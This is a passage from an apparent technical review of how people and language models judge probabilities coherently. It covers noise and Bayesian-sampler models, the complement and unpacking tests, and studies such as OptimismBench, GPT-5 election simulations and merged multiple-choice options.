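| P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d | 26.2 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.7 |
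| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d | 52.7 |

The model fits very well considering it has only one free parameter. In an earlier experiment with 83 people, the first combination averaged 0.66 points. Costello and Watts conclude that people's judgments follow probability theory once the noise cancels out, and that rules of thumb would be very unlikely to produce such exact cancellation.

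However, the combinations are a weaker test than they look. Someone who answered 25% to every question would score 0, 25 and 50, almost exactly the human figures. People don't answer that way, but the example shows that any answer of the form "a constant plus a multiple of p" gives the same pattern, whether the pull is toward one half or some other number. Asking about an event and its negation would distinguish these cases, because the two answers sum to 1 for the noisy judge and 0.5 for the person who always says 25%. The experiment didn't include that pair, and Costello and Watts rely on older studies for that prediction.

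Random error also affects tests that count violations of probability rules. If A almost never happens without B, then "A" and "A and B" have nearly the same true probability, and a noisy judge will rank them the wrong way round almost half the time. The students rated a conjunction above one of its parts in 46% of cases. Students with a higher estimated d did so more often (the correlation was 0.57), but part of that correlation probably arises because the estimates of d used the same answers.

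### The same average from a prior

The pull toward the middle can result from sensible reasoning. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, consider a judge who remembers or imagines only a few cases. If someone pictures one throw at a coconut and it hits, the raw frequency of hits is 100%, which is an absurd estimate of the chance of hitting. A sensible judge combines the few cases with a prior, which is a general expectation about probabilities before seeing any cases.

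In the Bayesian sampler, this amounts to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the N sampled cases. With S successes in the sample, the judge reports

(S + β) / (N + 2β).

One hit in one throw gives 2/3 if β is 1. Over many samples, the average report is

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β),

which is the noise model's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). For example, eight cases and a β of 1 give d = 0.1, so the five-part total is again 1.3. The human figure of about 0.25 would correspond to just two cases with the same prior. Zhu and colleagues argue that the sampler gives up some coherence for better accuracy, and that a judge who draws new cases for each question would rarely be coherent anyway.

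Average answers can distinguish the two models for conditional probabilities, but not for single events or for "and" and "or" questions. The noisy judge works out P(A | B) from two faulty counts, one of cases that look like both A and B and one of cases that look like B. The sampler draws cases of B directly and pulls the result toward one half, as it does with any other answer. The two methods give different averages when A and B are strongly linked and are both rare or both common.

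Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about two rare kinds of weather in England, "icy" and "frosty", and two common kinds, "normal" and "typical". For each pair, they calculated four combinations of the answers that should average zero under the noise model. Seven of the eight results differed reliably from zero, in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also fit the average answers of 40 participants best, compared with 18 for the noise model. In a second experiment, with 84 people and more weakly linked events, the sampler fit 52 best.

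Individual answers distinguish the two models less clearly than averages do. The sampler's answers are never below β/(N + 2β), so with eight cases and a β of 1 they all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, while a noisy judge will occasionally answer 0 or 1. When Zhu and colleagues fitted every answer instead of the averages, the sampler fit better than the noise model only if they limited the number of cases to about 17. With larger samples, the noise model fit as well or better. They also concede that a noisy judge who drew cases of B directly would match the sampler's averages, so their experiments are better evidence about how people form conditional probabilities than about whether the pull comes from noise or a prior.

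### The first test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, were the first to try the eight combinations on language models. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. Of the 24 pairs of events, half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 and half were about politics and society, such as whether Greece would have left the EU by 2025. For each pair, the models separately judged A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A and not B" and "B and not A". Zhu and Griffiths instructed them to reply with only a number.

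All four models showed the human pattern. The balanced combinations were closest to zero, those with one extra plus were further above it, and those with two extra pluses further still. Zhu and Griffiths chart the sizes without listing them, but for scale they describe a judge who draws no cases and relies entirely on the prior. This judge answers 0.5 every time, which produces deviations of 0.5 and 1. The larger model in each family deviated less than the smaller one, though none was fully coherent.

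Zhu and Griffiths also sent each prompt five times with the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, at 1. The variance of the five answers was highest when their average was near 0.5 and lowest near 0 and 1, an inverted U that also appears in people's repeated judgments. The Bayesian sampler predicts this shape, because the variance of its reports is

N/(N + 2β)² × p(1 − p).

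Drawing more cases lowers the curve, and a stronger prior narrows it by moving its two ends toward the middle. The larger models had lower and wider curves, as if they drew more cases and relied less on a prior.

The inverted U is only modest evidence for the sampler. Answers that average near 0 or 1 have less room to vary, so the limits of the scale could produce a similar shape. Five answers also give only a rough estimate of a variance. The original noise model, where the judge goes through every memory, predicts the same variance for all events. If the noisy judge instead draws a random sample of memories, the model also predicts an inverted U. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't clearly favour either model. They prefer the sampler because training a model to predict the next word can, under certain assumptions, amount to a form of Bayesian inference. One assumption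 is that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they admit may not hold for tokens in a text.

Their questions also don't determine which value the answers are pulled toward, because none pairs an event with its plain opposite. Suppose a model's answers are 0.8p + 0.1, a mild pull toward one half. The combinations with one more plus sign than minus signs then average 0.1. They also average 0.1 if the answers are 0.5p + 0.1, a strong pull toward 0.2. The answers for an event and its opposite would distinguish the two cases, since they sum to 1 in the first and 0.7 in the second.

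### Newer models

The models in this test are now very old, and Zhu and Griffiths gave them no chance to reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, object that the test used only toy settings with two events. Their own coherence test uses real forecasting questions and elicits probabilities both separately and jointly. In another part of their study, on updating probabilities from evidence, language models without reasoning violated Bayes' rule, while recent reasoning models calculated the exact answer when the problem fully specified it. Requiring an immediate number may therefore explain much of the 2024 pattern.

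Several results from Potash suggest that current models have no strong common pull toward one half. The models he tested judged each possible state of a hidden cause in a separate session, and the median sum of the probabilities was within 0.02 of 1 for every model. This is a limited test because most of the causes had only two states, and the noise model also predicts a sum of 1 in that case. The stronger evidence is that between 6.6% and 9.6% of each model's answers were at most 0.01 or at least 0.99. A Bayesian sampler with a fixed prior and sample size can give such answers only if its d is 0.01 or less.

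Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give higher direct answers than the ones Potash computed from their other probabilities, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower ones. If all three had similar underlying beliefs and a pull toward one half, they should have leaned the same way on the same items. But many of Potash's questions are close to calculations, and models may behave differently on open-ended forecasts.

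### Variation and pull

Random error has two effects that call for different remedies: variation, the scatter of repeated answers around their average, and pull, the distance between that average and p.

For an event with a p of 0.1, a Bayesian sampler with eight cases and a β of 1 gives answers that average 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.085. The mean of 100 answers has a standard deviation of only 0.0085, but it is still centred on 0.18 rather than 0.1.

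At a temperature of 0, a language model almost always picks its most probable token, so its answers hardly vary between runs. The models' probability judgments were still incoherent at this setting. In the first version of their paper, Zhu and Griffiths say that raising the temperature increased the average incoherence only slightly, so most of it can't have come from variation between runs.

Persistent incoherence, the part of a contradiction that remains after averaging, therefore doesn't prove a framing effect. Potash averages over three wordings to isolate it, which removes the scatter but would leave any systematic pull on the judgments. When the average probabilities for five parts total 1.3, the judgments are persistently incoherent even if wording has no effect on the judge.

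Variation causes a different problem when testers average the absolute size of the complement gap. Suppose a model's answers to an event and its opposite are each correct on average but have a standard deviation of 0.05. The signed gap averages zero, but the absolute gap averages about 0.056 because errors in both directions count as positive. A reader could easily mistake this for an effect of negation.

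### The control arms of a framing test

A framing test should therefore compare the effect of the change being studied with the effects of changes that shouldn't matter. Suppose the first question is "Will the bridge open by June 2027?" Each row below gives a second question to ask in a separate session.

| Arm | Second question | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Will the bridge open by June 2027? | Variation between runs |
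| Paraphrase | Is the bridge going to open by June 2027? | Variation between runs and sensitivity to harmless rewording |
| Negation | Will the bridge fail to open by June 2027? | The same two, and any effect of negation |
| Unpacking | Will the bridge open by June 2027, whether on schedule or after a delay? | The same two, and any effect of the list |

For the negation arm, the tester subtracts the second answer from 1 before comparing it with the first. Let r be the variance between runs, w the extra variance between harmless wordings, and f the average squared shift due to negation itself. If these sources are independent and the negated question is no noisier than the others, the average squared differences are

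- repeat: 2r
- paraphrase: 2r + 2w
- negation: 2r + 2w + f

Subtracting the second line from the third leaves f, the effect of negation. Suppose the three arms give 0.0050, 0.0082 and 0.0118. Then f is 0.0036, equivalent to a typical shift of six percentage points. A tester with only the third arm would take the square root of 0.0118 and report almost eleven points.

The repeat and paraphrase arms don't deal with a pull toward the middle when a tester adds up separately judged parts. Both have the same pull as the original question, so comparing them with it doesn't reveal the pull, yet the sum of n parts exceeds the judged whole by (n − 1)d. One solution is to divide the same event into n parts in a second way that doesn't bring new possibilities to mind, such as by ranges of dates, and to compare the two totals, since the pull adds the same amount to both.

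Another solution is to ask for a single judgment of the whole list, as in the last row of the table. The comparison is then between two single answers, so a constant d doesn't affect the difference. Zhu and colleagues note that the noise model can't explain why people's answers change in this kind of comparison. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, find the same limit in the plain Bayesian sampler, which reproduces the excess from separately judged parts but not the effects of typical and atypical lists. Those effects arise only if the first case a judge remembers depends on the description and influences the cases remembered next.

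Even this comparison can mislead if the longer description is harder to judge. Both models allow more error, or fewer sampled cases, for "and" and "or" questions. If d rises from 0.1 for the short description to 0.15 for the list, the judgment for an event with a p of 0.2 rises from 0.26 to 0.29, which looks like an unpacking effect. But the judgment for an event with a p of 0.8 falls from 0.74 to 0.71, and under support theory a list should never lower the judgment. A test should therefore include both likely and unlikely events.

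The same applies to negation. If the error rate is d for the plain question and e for the negated one, the average complement gap is (d − e)(1 − 2p). If d is 0.1 and e is 0.2, the gap is −0.08 when p is 0.1 and +0.08 when p is 0.9. The average gap across such events could be zero even though negated questions have twice the error rate.

Without a paraphrase arm, results from Paleka and colleagues could suggest that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, had serious trouble with negation. They counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as large as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. On questions from forecasting platforms, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, but it also failed 56% of the paraphrase checks. With 200 checks of each kind, the difference is about four failures. On questions generated from news articles, it failed slightly fewer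 negation checks (52%) than paraphrase checks (53%).

Most of o1-mini's negation failures could therefore have a cause other than negation. Negation may still have a small effect. On the news questions, the average violation was somewhat larger for negation than for paraphrase (0.08 against 0.06), but on the platform questions it was 0.07 for both. None of the ten kinds of check repeats an identical prompt, so the paraphrase failures could come from variation between runs, sensitivity to rewording, or both. An older test by Fluri and colleagues did repeat prompts, and its results suggest that variation between runs is the smaller part, but the share could be quite different for a reasoning model.

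## The complement test: asking about an event and its opposite

The complement test is the easiest coherence test to run because it needs only two questions per event. However, small choices in wording and procedure can create or hide a gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.

### Writing the questions and asking them

A tester starts with a question such as "Will the bridge open by June 2027?" and writes its exact negation, "Will the bridge fail to open by June 2027?" The question "Will the bridge open after June 2027?" is not the negation, because it leaves out the possibility that the bridge never opens. A coherent model could answer 0.5 to the original question and 0.3 to this one. A tester who treated the two as complements would wrongly record a gap of −0.2, because the answers sum to 0.8 instead of 1.

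The resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer to a question is yes, must also cover every case. If the original question resolves to no when the builder cancels the project, the negated question must resolve to yes. One way to ensure this is to give both questions the same criteria and add that the negated question resolves to yes whenever the original resolves to no.

A side experiment in *OptimismBench* applies the complement formula to pairs that aren't true complements. One pair asks how strongly the model would recommend that a council approve a bike lane plan in its current form, and how strongly it would recommend postponing the plan for further study. The council could also reject the plan, so a coherent adviser might recommend neither. For six of seven models, the average total fell between 13 and 70 points short of 100. Nothing required the totals to reach 100,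 but *OptimismBench* interprets the shortfall as caution.

Researchers who need many negations usually have a language model write them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to negate questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. A judge model approved 1,580 of the 1,581 negations. The researchers read 50 of these and found no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. This check matters because if a negation is faulty, even a coherent model can give the two questions probabilities that sum to much more or less than 1.

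The wording of the negative question can also affect the answer. Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because people can take "Is the label not X?" as a leading question.

The tester then asks the two questions in separate sessions, because in a shared session a model that has already answered 0.3 can subtract it from 1. Finally, the tester adds the two answers and subtracts 1, keeping the sign. A gap of +0.2 means the two answers are too high in total, and a gap of −0.2 means they are too low. The tester should report both the average signed gap and the average absolute gap, because positive and negative gaps cancel out in the signed average and random variation inflates the absolute average.

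Repeating the questions shows how much of the absolute gap is random variation. Li and colleagues did this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked every question twice, took the difference between the two totals for each pair and divided it by √2. The result, 0.013, estimates the absolute gap that a coherent model with the same variation would have. Jev's actual gap averaged 0.064, so most of it was not random variation.

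### The two errors behind a gap

Let p be the true probability of the event, a the model's answer for the event and b its answer for the opposite. The errors are e₁ = a − p and e₂ = b − (1 − p). Adding them gives

e₁ + e₂ = a + b − 1,

which is the complement gap. If a model overestimates an event by 0.15 and underestimates its opposite by 0.15, the gap is therefore zero. Such a pair of errors is no rare coincidence. A model that wrongly believes an event is likely, and answers both questions from that belief, will always make errors that cancel out.

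Suppose the true probability is 0.30 and the model answers 0.45 for the event and 0.65 for the opposite. The errors are +0.15 and −0.05, so the gap is 0.10. The second answer implies a probability of 0.35 for the event, and averaging this with 0.45 gives 0.40. The mean squared error of the two answers is (0.0225 + 0.0025)/2 = 0.0125, and the squared error of the average is 0.0100.

The improvement of 0.0025 depends only on the gap. Let g be the gap and m the average of the two implied probabilities, which are then m + g/2 and m − g/2. For any target t,

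½(m + g/2 − t)² + ½(m − g/2 − t)² = (m − t)² + g²/4.

Averaging the probabilities that the two framings imply for the event always lowers the mean squared error by a quarter of the squared gap between them. This holds whether the error is measured against the true probability or against the outcome coded as 0 or 1, so the Brier score improves by the same amount.

The guarantee is only that the average does at least as well as the typical result of the two framings, and it can still do worse than the better one. In the example, the negated question alone implies 0.35, which has a squared error of 0.0025, so a user would do better relying on that question than averaging. The error left after averaging is (e₁ − e₂)/2, which is also 0.10 here. The gap doesn't determine this error, because the gap is e₁ + e₂.

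Averaging the two framings can improve on a typical single framing without improving on the better one, as results from Yuan and colleagues show. They asked GPT-5.1, with web search, each question separately and found a mean squared gap of 0.0468, so averaging would lower the Brier score by about 0.0117 relative to a typical single framing. The Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on the negated ones, for an average of 0.1641. Subtracting the gain leaves about 0.152, no better than the score on the original questions alone. Outcome uncertainty is the same for a question and its negation, so GPT-5.1 must have had worse calibration or resolution on the negated questions.

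Much of that gap came from variation between runs. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of each question, the mean squared gap fell to 0.0112. Averaging ten independent runs leaves a tenth of the variance between runs, which implies that the persistent part of the mean squared gap was about 0.007, or 15% of the original. Its square root, about 0.085, is the typical size of the persistent gap. The gap also depended on the kind of question. With single runs, the mean squared gap was 0.077 on questions from prediction markets and 0.016 on questions generated from datasets such as share prices.

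### Sixteen models and sixty scenarios

*OptimismBench* uses the complement test to look for optimism. It has 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, new businesses, exercise routines and public policy. In one of them, a student has attended most classes but feels less sure of some topics. The model gives the probability that the student passes the exam, on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately the probability that the student does not pass. The score for each pair, called Skew, is

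Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Fourteen of the 16 models had positive average scores, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7. Each model answered every question five or ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about two or three points on either side, so chance can't explain these scores. However, the selection of scenarios may have moved the scores closer to zero. The researchers reviewed the wording of any pair whose total missed 100 by more than 20 points on average. This is a sensible way to find bad negations, but it could also remove correctly worded pairs that the models judged inconsistently.

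The gap disappeared in 15 control items that stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. The models can evidently handle a negated question when they only need to subtract a known number from 100. The sign of the score stayed the same when the researchers changed the system prompt or the temperature, or made the scenario about "you" or a friend. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied more between models (standard deviation 7.2 points) than between languages (1.5 points).

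*OptimismBench* also compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models that developers made from them through further training.

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
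| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The table suggests that the further training shifts the score in a consistent direction within a model family, since all five Qwen scores fell and all four Llama scores rose. It gives weaker support to *OptimismBench*'s conclusion that the training sets the sign of the bias, because three of the Qwen scores kept their sign and the other two either started or ended within half a point of zero. Some rows are also less reliable, because the two larger Llama base models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time.

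### Overclaiming or optimism?

The formula for Skew simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, the complement gap in percentage points, so swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that answers 70 for success and 40 for failure scores +10, and so does a model that answers 40 for success and 70 for failure, though the second does not seem optimistic. A model that gives every venture a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure scores zero.

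The paper's own examples have the same problem. Its abstract describes a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The Skew is −15, which would count as pessimistic. In the exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The paper calls this pessimistic because the Skew is −8, even though both answers imply that the student will probably pass.

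A positive Skew shows overclaiming, meaning the two probabilities are too high in total, but only the separate averages for success and failure could show optimism. An appendix reports these averages for six models as distances from 50, based on a smaller set of runs. The table converts the distances back to averages, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
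|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic under Skew and Sonnet 4.6 counts as pessimistic, but Haiku and Gemini Pro lean further toward failure than Sonnet does. GPT-5.4 also rates failure slightly higher than success. Only GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini Flash 3 rate success higher, and by less than three points. *OptimismBench* acknowledges that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers and is not simply optimistic, but its headline count of fourteen optimistic models doesn't reflect this distinction.

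Even the last column is useful only for comparing models with one another. It can't show whether a model is too optimistic, because the scenarios are invented. Nobody knows how often the student or the business would succeed, so a lean toward failure might be correct.

The overclaiming still needs an explanation. The original version of support theory predicts a gap of zero for plain negations ("passes" and "does not pass"), which most of the pairs use. The noise model from the previous section can explain only a small gap. If negated questions have a different error rate, the average gap is the difference in error rates times 1 − 2p. The averages in the table imply success probabilities (p) between 46% and 51%, so 1 − 2p is at most about 0.08. A difference of 0.2 between the error rates would produce a gap of less than two points.

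A simpler possibility is that models tend to assign a higher probability to whichever outcome the question names. This would fit the extension of support theory by Idson and colleagues, which treats the focal hypothesis differently from the alternative. Researchers could test this with outcomes that are neither good nor bad, such as whether a town's next mayor will be left-handed. If the gap were just as large for these outcomes, the difference between success and failure would not explain it.

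### GPT-5 with its earlier answers in view

Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the 2020 election survey with GPT-5 playing 553 participants, each matched to a real one by age, sex, education and home state. The model's probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state had a sum that differed from 1 by an average absolute amount of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people. Because the model answered in whole percentages, this average is equivalent to about seven one-point errors in 1,659 pairs.

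GPT-5 did less well on combinations of two states. It rated the combination as more likely than at least one of the two results in 18.8% of its conjunction judgments, while people did so in 58.5% of theirs.

The near-zero gap is probably due in large part to the design. To imitate human memory, the researchers included the model's last seven questions and answers in every prompt. The six questions about single states came first, so when the model judged Trump's chances in Ohio, the prompt still contained any answer it had already given about Biden in Ohio. The model only had to subtract that number from 100. The study shows that GPT-5 stays consistent with an answer in its prompt, which is much easier than giving consistent answers in separate sessions.

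The conjunction errors fit this explanation. By the time the model judged most of the combinations, its single-state answers had dropped out of the seven-answer window, so it no longer had the numbers that the combinations needed to be consistent with. Imannezhad and colleagues expect memory to affect coherence only slightly, but they didn't test other window lengths.

The choice of election is a smaller problem. Imannezhad and colleagues ran the test five years after the vote and told the model to answer as if it did not know the result. A model that used the result anyway would answer 100 and 0 and pass the complement test trivially. GPT-5 evidently didn't do this, since it gave Trump about ten points more than Biden in Georgia, a state Trump lost. They also ran a version with 100 of the simulated participants about the unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates of 2028. The complement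 gaps did not differ detectably from those in the original version, and conjunction errors fell to 12.9%.

In *OptimismBench*, GPT-5.4 couldn't see its other answers, and its average gap was ten points. This suggests how much seeing the other answer might help, though the comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. Separate sessions don't always produce large gaps, as Potash's near-perfect sums show.

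### How models read a negated claim

Older models did badly when asked separately about uncertain claims and their negations. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) had GPT-4o write claims meant to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of being true, along with their negations, and checked them all by hand. They used 400 of the remaining 517 claims to test six models and 100 to test GPT-4o, averaging five answers per question.

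GPT-4o's totals were off by more than 5 percentage points in 82% of pairs and by more than 15 points in 46%. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the figures were 96.5% and 90.5%. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference on average.

These figures don't show whether the answers were too high or too low, because Freedman and Toni measured only the size of each deviation. Their prompt may also have affected the gaps, because it told the models to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities" when unsure. Answering 50% in those cases would make the gap smaller, but 70% could also count as moderate, and giving that answer to both a claim and its negation would produce a gap of 0.4.

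Another possible cause is that models overlook the negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open-weight models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

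A model that ignored the negation in a forecasting question would give the same probability, a, to both versions, and the gap would be 2a − 1. The gap would be +0.8 for a likely event (a = 0.9) and −0.8 for an unlikely one (a = 0.1). These gaps would average zero over a balanced set of questions, so the signed average would hide the problem. The mean squared gap would reveal it, but a few misreadings could make up most of that mean. If GPT-5.1 answered 0.05 to both versions of a question about an unlikely event, the squared gap would be 0.81. If 6% of pairs were like this, they could account for its entire mean squared gap in the tests by Yuan and colleagues.

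The results of Yoon and colleagues may not carry over to forecasting. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. A model is probably less likely to misread "Will the bridge fail to open?" because that is an ordinary question.

Li and colleagues separated the effect of the word "not" from that of the event it describes. They had models classify short texts using three labels, exactly one of which applied to each text. For each label X, they asked the model whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was "either Y or Z", where Y and Z were the other two labels. Across the three labels, a coherent model must give the plain statement an average probability of 1/3 and each version of the opposite an average of 2/3. Researchers can therefore tell whether the probabilities for the statement or for its opposite are off without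 knowing the correct labels.

| Model and method | X (should be 0.333) | Not X (should be 0.667) | Either Y or Z (should be 0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.380 | 0.674 | 0.624 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first-token probabilities | 0.238 | 0.498 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated numbers | 0.342 | 0.713 | not tested |

The average signed gap for "not X" was −0.264 for Qwen's first-token probabilities and +0.054 for its stated numbers, so the direction of the gap can change with how the tester obtains the probability. With first-token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The model rated "either Y or Z" even lower than "not X", so the word "not" was not the main cause.

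Jev's probabilities and Qwen's stated numbers had the same average gap of +0.054, but for different reasons. Jev's probabilities were too high for the plain statements and, on average, almost exactly right for the negated ones. Qwen's stated numbers were nearly right for the plain statements and too high for the negated ones. The average gap alone does not show this difference. However, Li and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so some of the differences may come from sensitivity to rewording in general.

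Models might also interpret negative words for probability differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with older surveys of people. The models gave higher numbers than people for both positive words, such as "likely", and negative ones, such as "unlikely". The gap was about two points larger for the negative words, but the researchers call this difference "suggestive rather than established". It was no longer statistically significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

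On average, the models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 4.3 points less than 100, compared with 15 points less for people. A model that first judged an event "likely" and its opposite "unlikely", then turned the words into numbers, would have a complement gap of about −0.04. The meanings of these words therefore can't explain the positive gaps in *OptimismBench*. But Petridis and colleagues studied the words on their own, and a negated question about a real event might have a different effect.

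### Easy passes

A forecaster can pass the complement test without knowing anything about the events. In the three-candidate elections, for example, it could give each candidate the same chance of winning.

Confident answers can also make the test too easy. Jev's absolute gap averaged 0.142 when its answer to the plain statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. If an event is almost impossible, a model that answers both questions accurately will give probabilities near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for a gap. A question set full of questions with obvious answers will therefore make most models look coherent, and two models' gaps are comparable only if their answers are about equally confident.

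Some answer formats leave no room for a gap because they force the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the case when Jev chooses among the three labels in a single question. When Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

Even asking the two questions in separate sessions doesn't guarantee a demanding test of a reasoning model. Asked "Will the bridge fail to open by June 2027?", the model could estimate the probability that the bridge opens and subtract it from 1. If it estimates that probability the same way in both sessions, its two answers will sum to 1 apart from variation between runs, even if the estimate is bad.

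## The unpacking test: comparing a whole with its parts

An unpacking test compares a model's probability for an event with its probabilities for the cases that make up the event. It can detect shifts that the complement test misses, because it changes the description of the event itself. The test has three versions, but only one isolates the effect of the description.

### Three versions

In this example, the first question is always "Will the bridge open in 2027?"

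| Version | What the tester compares with the first answer |
|---|---|
| Sum of parts | The total of the answers to "Will the bridge open in the first half of 2027?" and "Will the bridge open in the second half of 2027?" |
| Explicit list | The answer to "Will the bridge open in 2027, either in the first half of the year or in the second?" |
| Weighted sum over conditions | P(the builder gets a new loan) × P(the bridge opens in 2027 given the loan) + P(no loan) × P(the bridge opens in 2027 given no loan) |

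A coherent model's first answer matches all three. The explicit list tests the central claim of support theory, that a list has at least as much support as the general description it replaces. The sum of parts is a weaker test of the theory, because random error alone can make the estimates for n parts of an event with probability 1 add up to 1 + (n − 2)d, where d is the error rate.

The weighted sum tests only the law of total probability. The model judges the event under two assumptions about the loan, and support theory doesn't predict whether the sum should be higher or lower than the direct answer.

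A tester who runs the first two versions on the same event can split the total difference into two steps:

sum of parts − whole = (list − whole) + (sum of parts − list).

The first bracket is the unpacking effect. The second is the part of subadditivity that Rottenstreich and Tversky found between the probability judged for a list and the sum of the probabilities judged separately for its items.

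### A direct test of the unpacking claim

Li and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test of the unpacking claim on AI models. Each text had exactly one of three labels, so "not X" is a more general description of the same event as "either Y or Z". They also asked about Y and Z separately. Their averages can therefore be used to compare "not X" with "either Y or Z", and "either Y or Z" with the sum of the separate judgments for Y and Z.

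| Model and method | Not X | Either Y or Z | Y and Z separately, added | List − whole | Parts − list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.674 | 0.624 | 0.760 | −0.050 | +0.136 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first-token probabilities | 0.498 | 0.435 | 0.476 | −0.063 | +0.041 |

Neither model shows the unpacking effect. Both gave the list a lower probability than the general description, the opposite of what support theory predicts. Jev is still subadditive overall, because its separate answers for Y and Z total more than its answer for "not X". Qwen is slightly superadditive, and its three single-label probabilities sum to 0.71.

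A pull toward one half could explain Jev's subadditivity without support theory. With d = 0.14, the noise formula turns an average probability of 1/3 into 0.38 and an average of 2/3 into 0.62, which almost exactly match Jev's averages for single labels and for lists. But the pull can't be constant, because a d of 0.14 would then keep all of Jev's expected answers above 0.14, and Jev gives some statements a probability of 0.1 or less.

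The experiment was unlikely to show an unpacking effect, because every prompt defined all three labels and stated that exactly one applied. Listing the labels therefore added no new possibilities. The general description was also a negation, which may itself affect the answer. A fairer test would use a category such as "disease" and leave its members out of the prompt that asks about the whole category.

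### Merged options in multiple-choice questions

Jev's probability for a label also depended on the answer format, differing by 0.09 on average between a yes/no question about that label and a question that offered all three labels. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, studied a related effect in vision decision models, which take an image and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They took 1,050 multiple-choice questions with three to six options, merged some of the options into one, such as "A or B", and asked again.

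In one question about the position of a guitar relative to a dog, the smallest model gave the correct option, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When Noh and colleagues merged "upper left" with "bottom right", the merged option got only 0.31, and the model gave a higher probability to "center", the only other option.

Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model gave the merged option a probability that was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its members' probabilities. In 31% of cases, it rated the merged option at least 5 points below the most likely member, which is incoherent because a whole can't be less likely than one of its parts. The average shortfall was between 8.7 and 9.3 points for the three middle-sized models and 5.4 points for the largest (26 billion parameters). The smallest model's shortfall was nearly the same on questions it originally answered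 correctly (11.0 points) as on the others (12.2 points), so ignorance of the answer can't be the main cause.

A pull toward equal shares can't explain these results either. After the merge, an equal share between the guitar question's two options would be 0.5, and the answer of 0.31 is below that. Noh and colleagues found that some kind of average of the members' probabilities predicted the merged option's probability better than their sum did. The model seems to treat "A or B" as a blend of two answers, one of them bad, when it should treat it as an answer that is right if either part is right. Multiple-choice questions rarely offer such options, so lack of training on them may be one reason.

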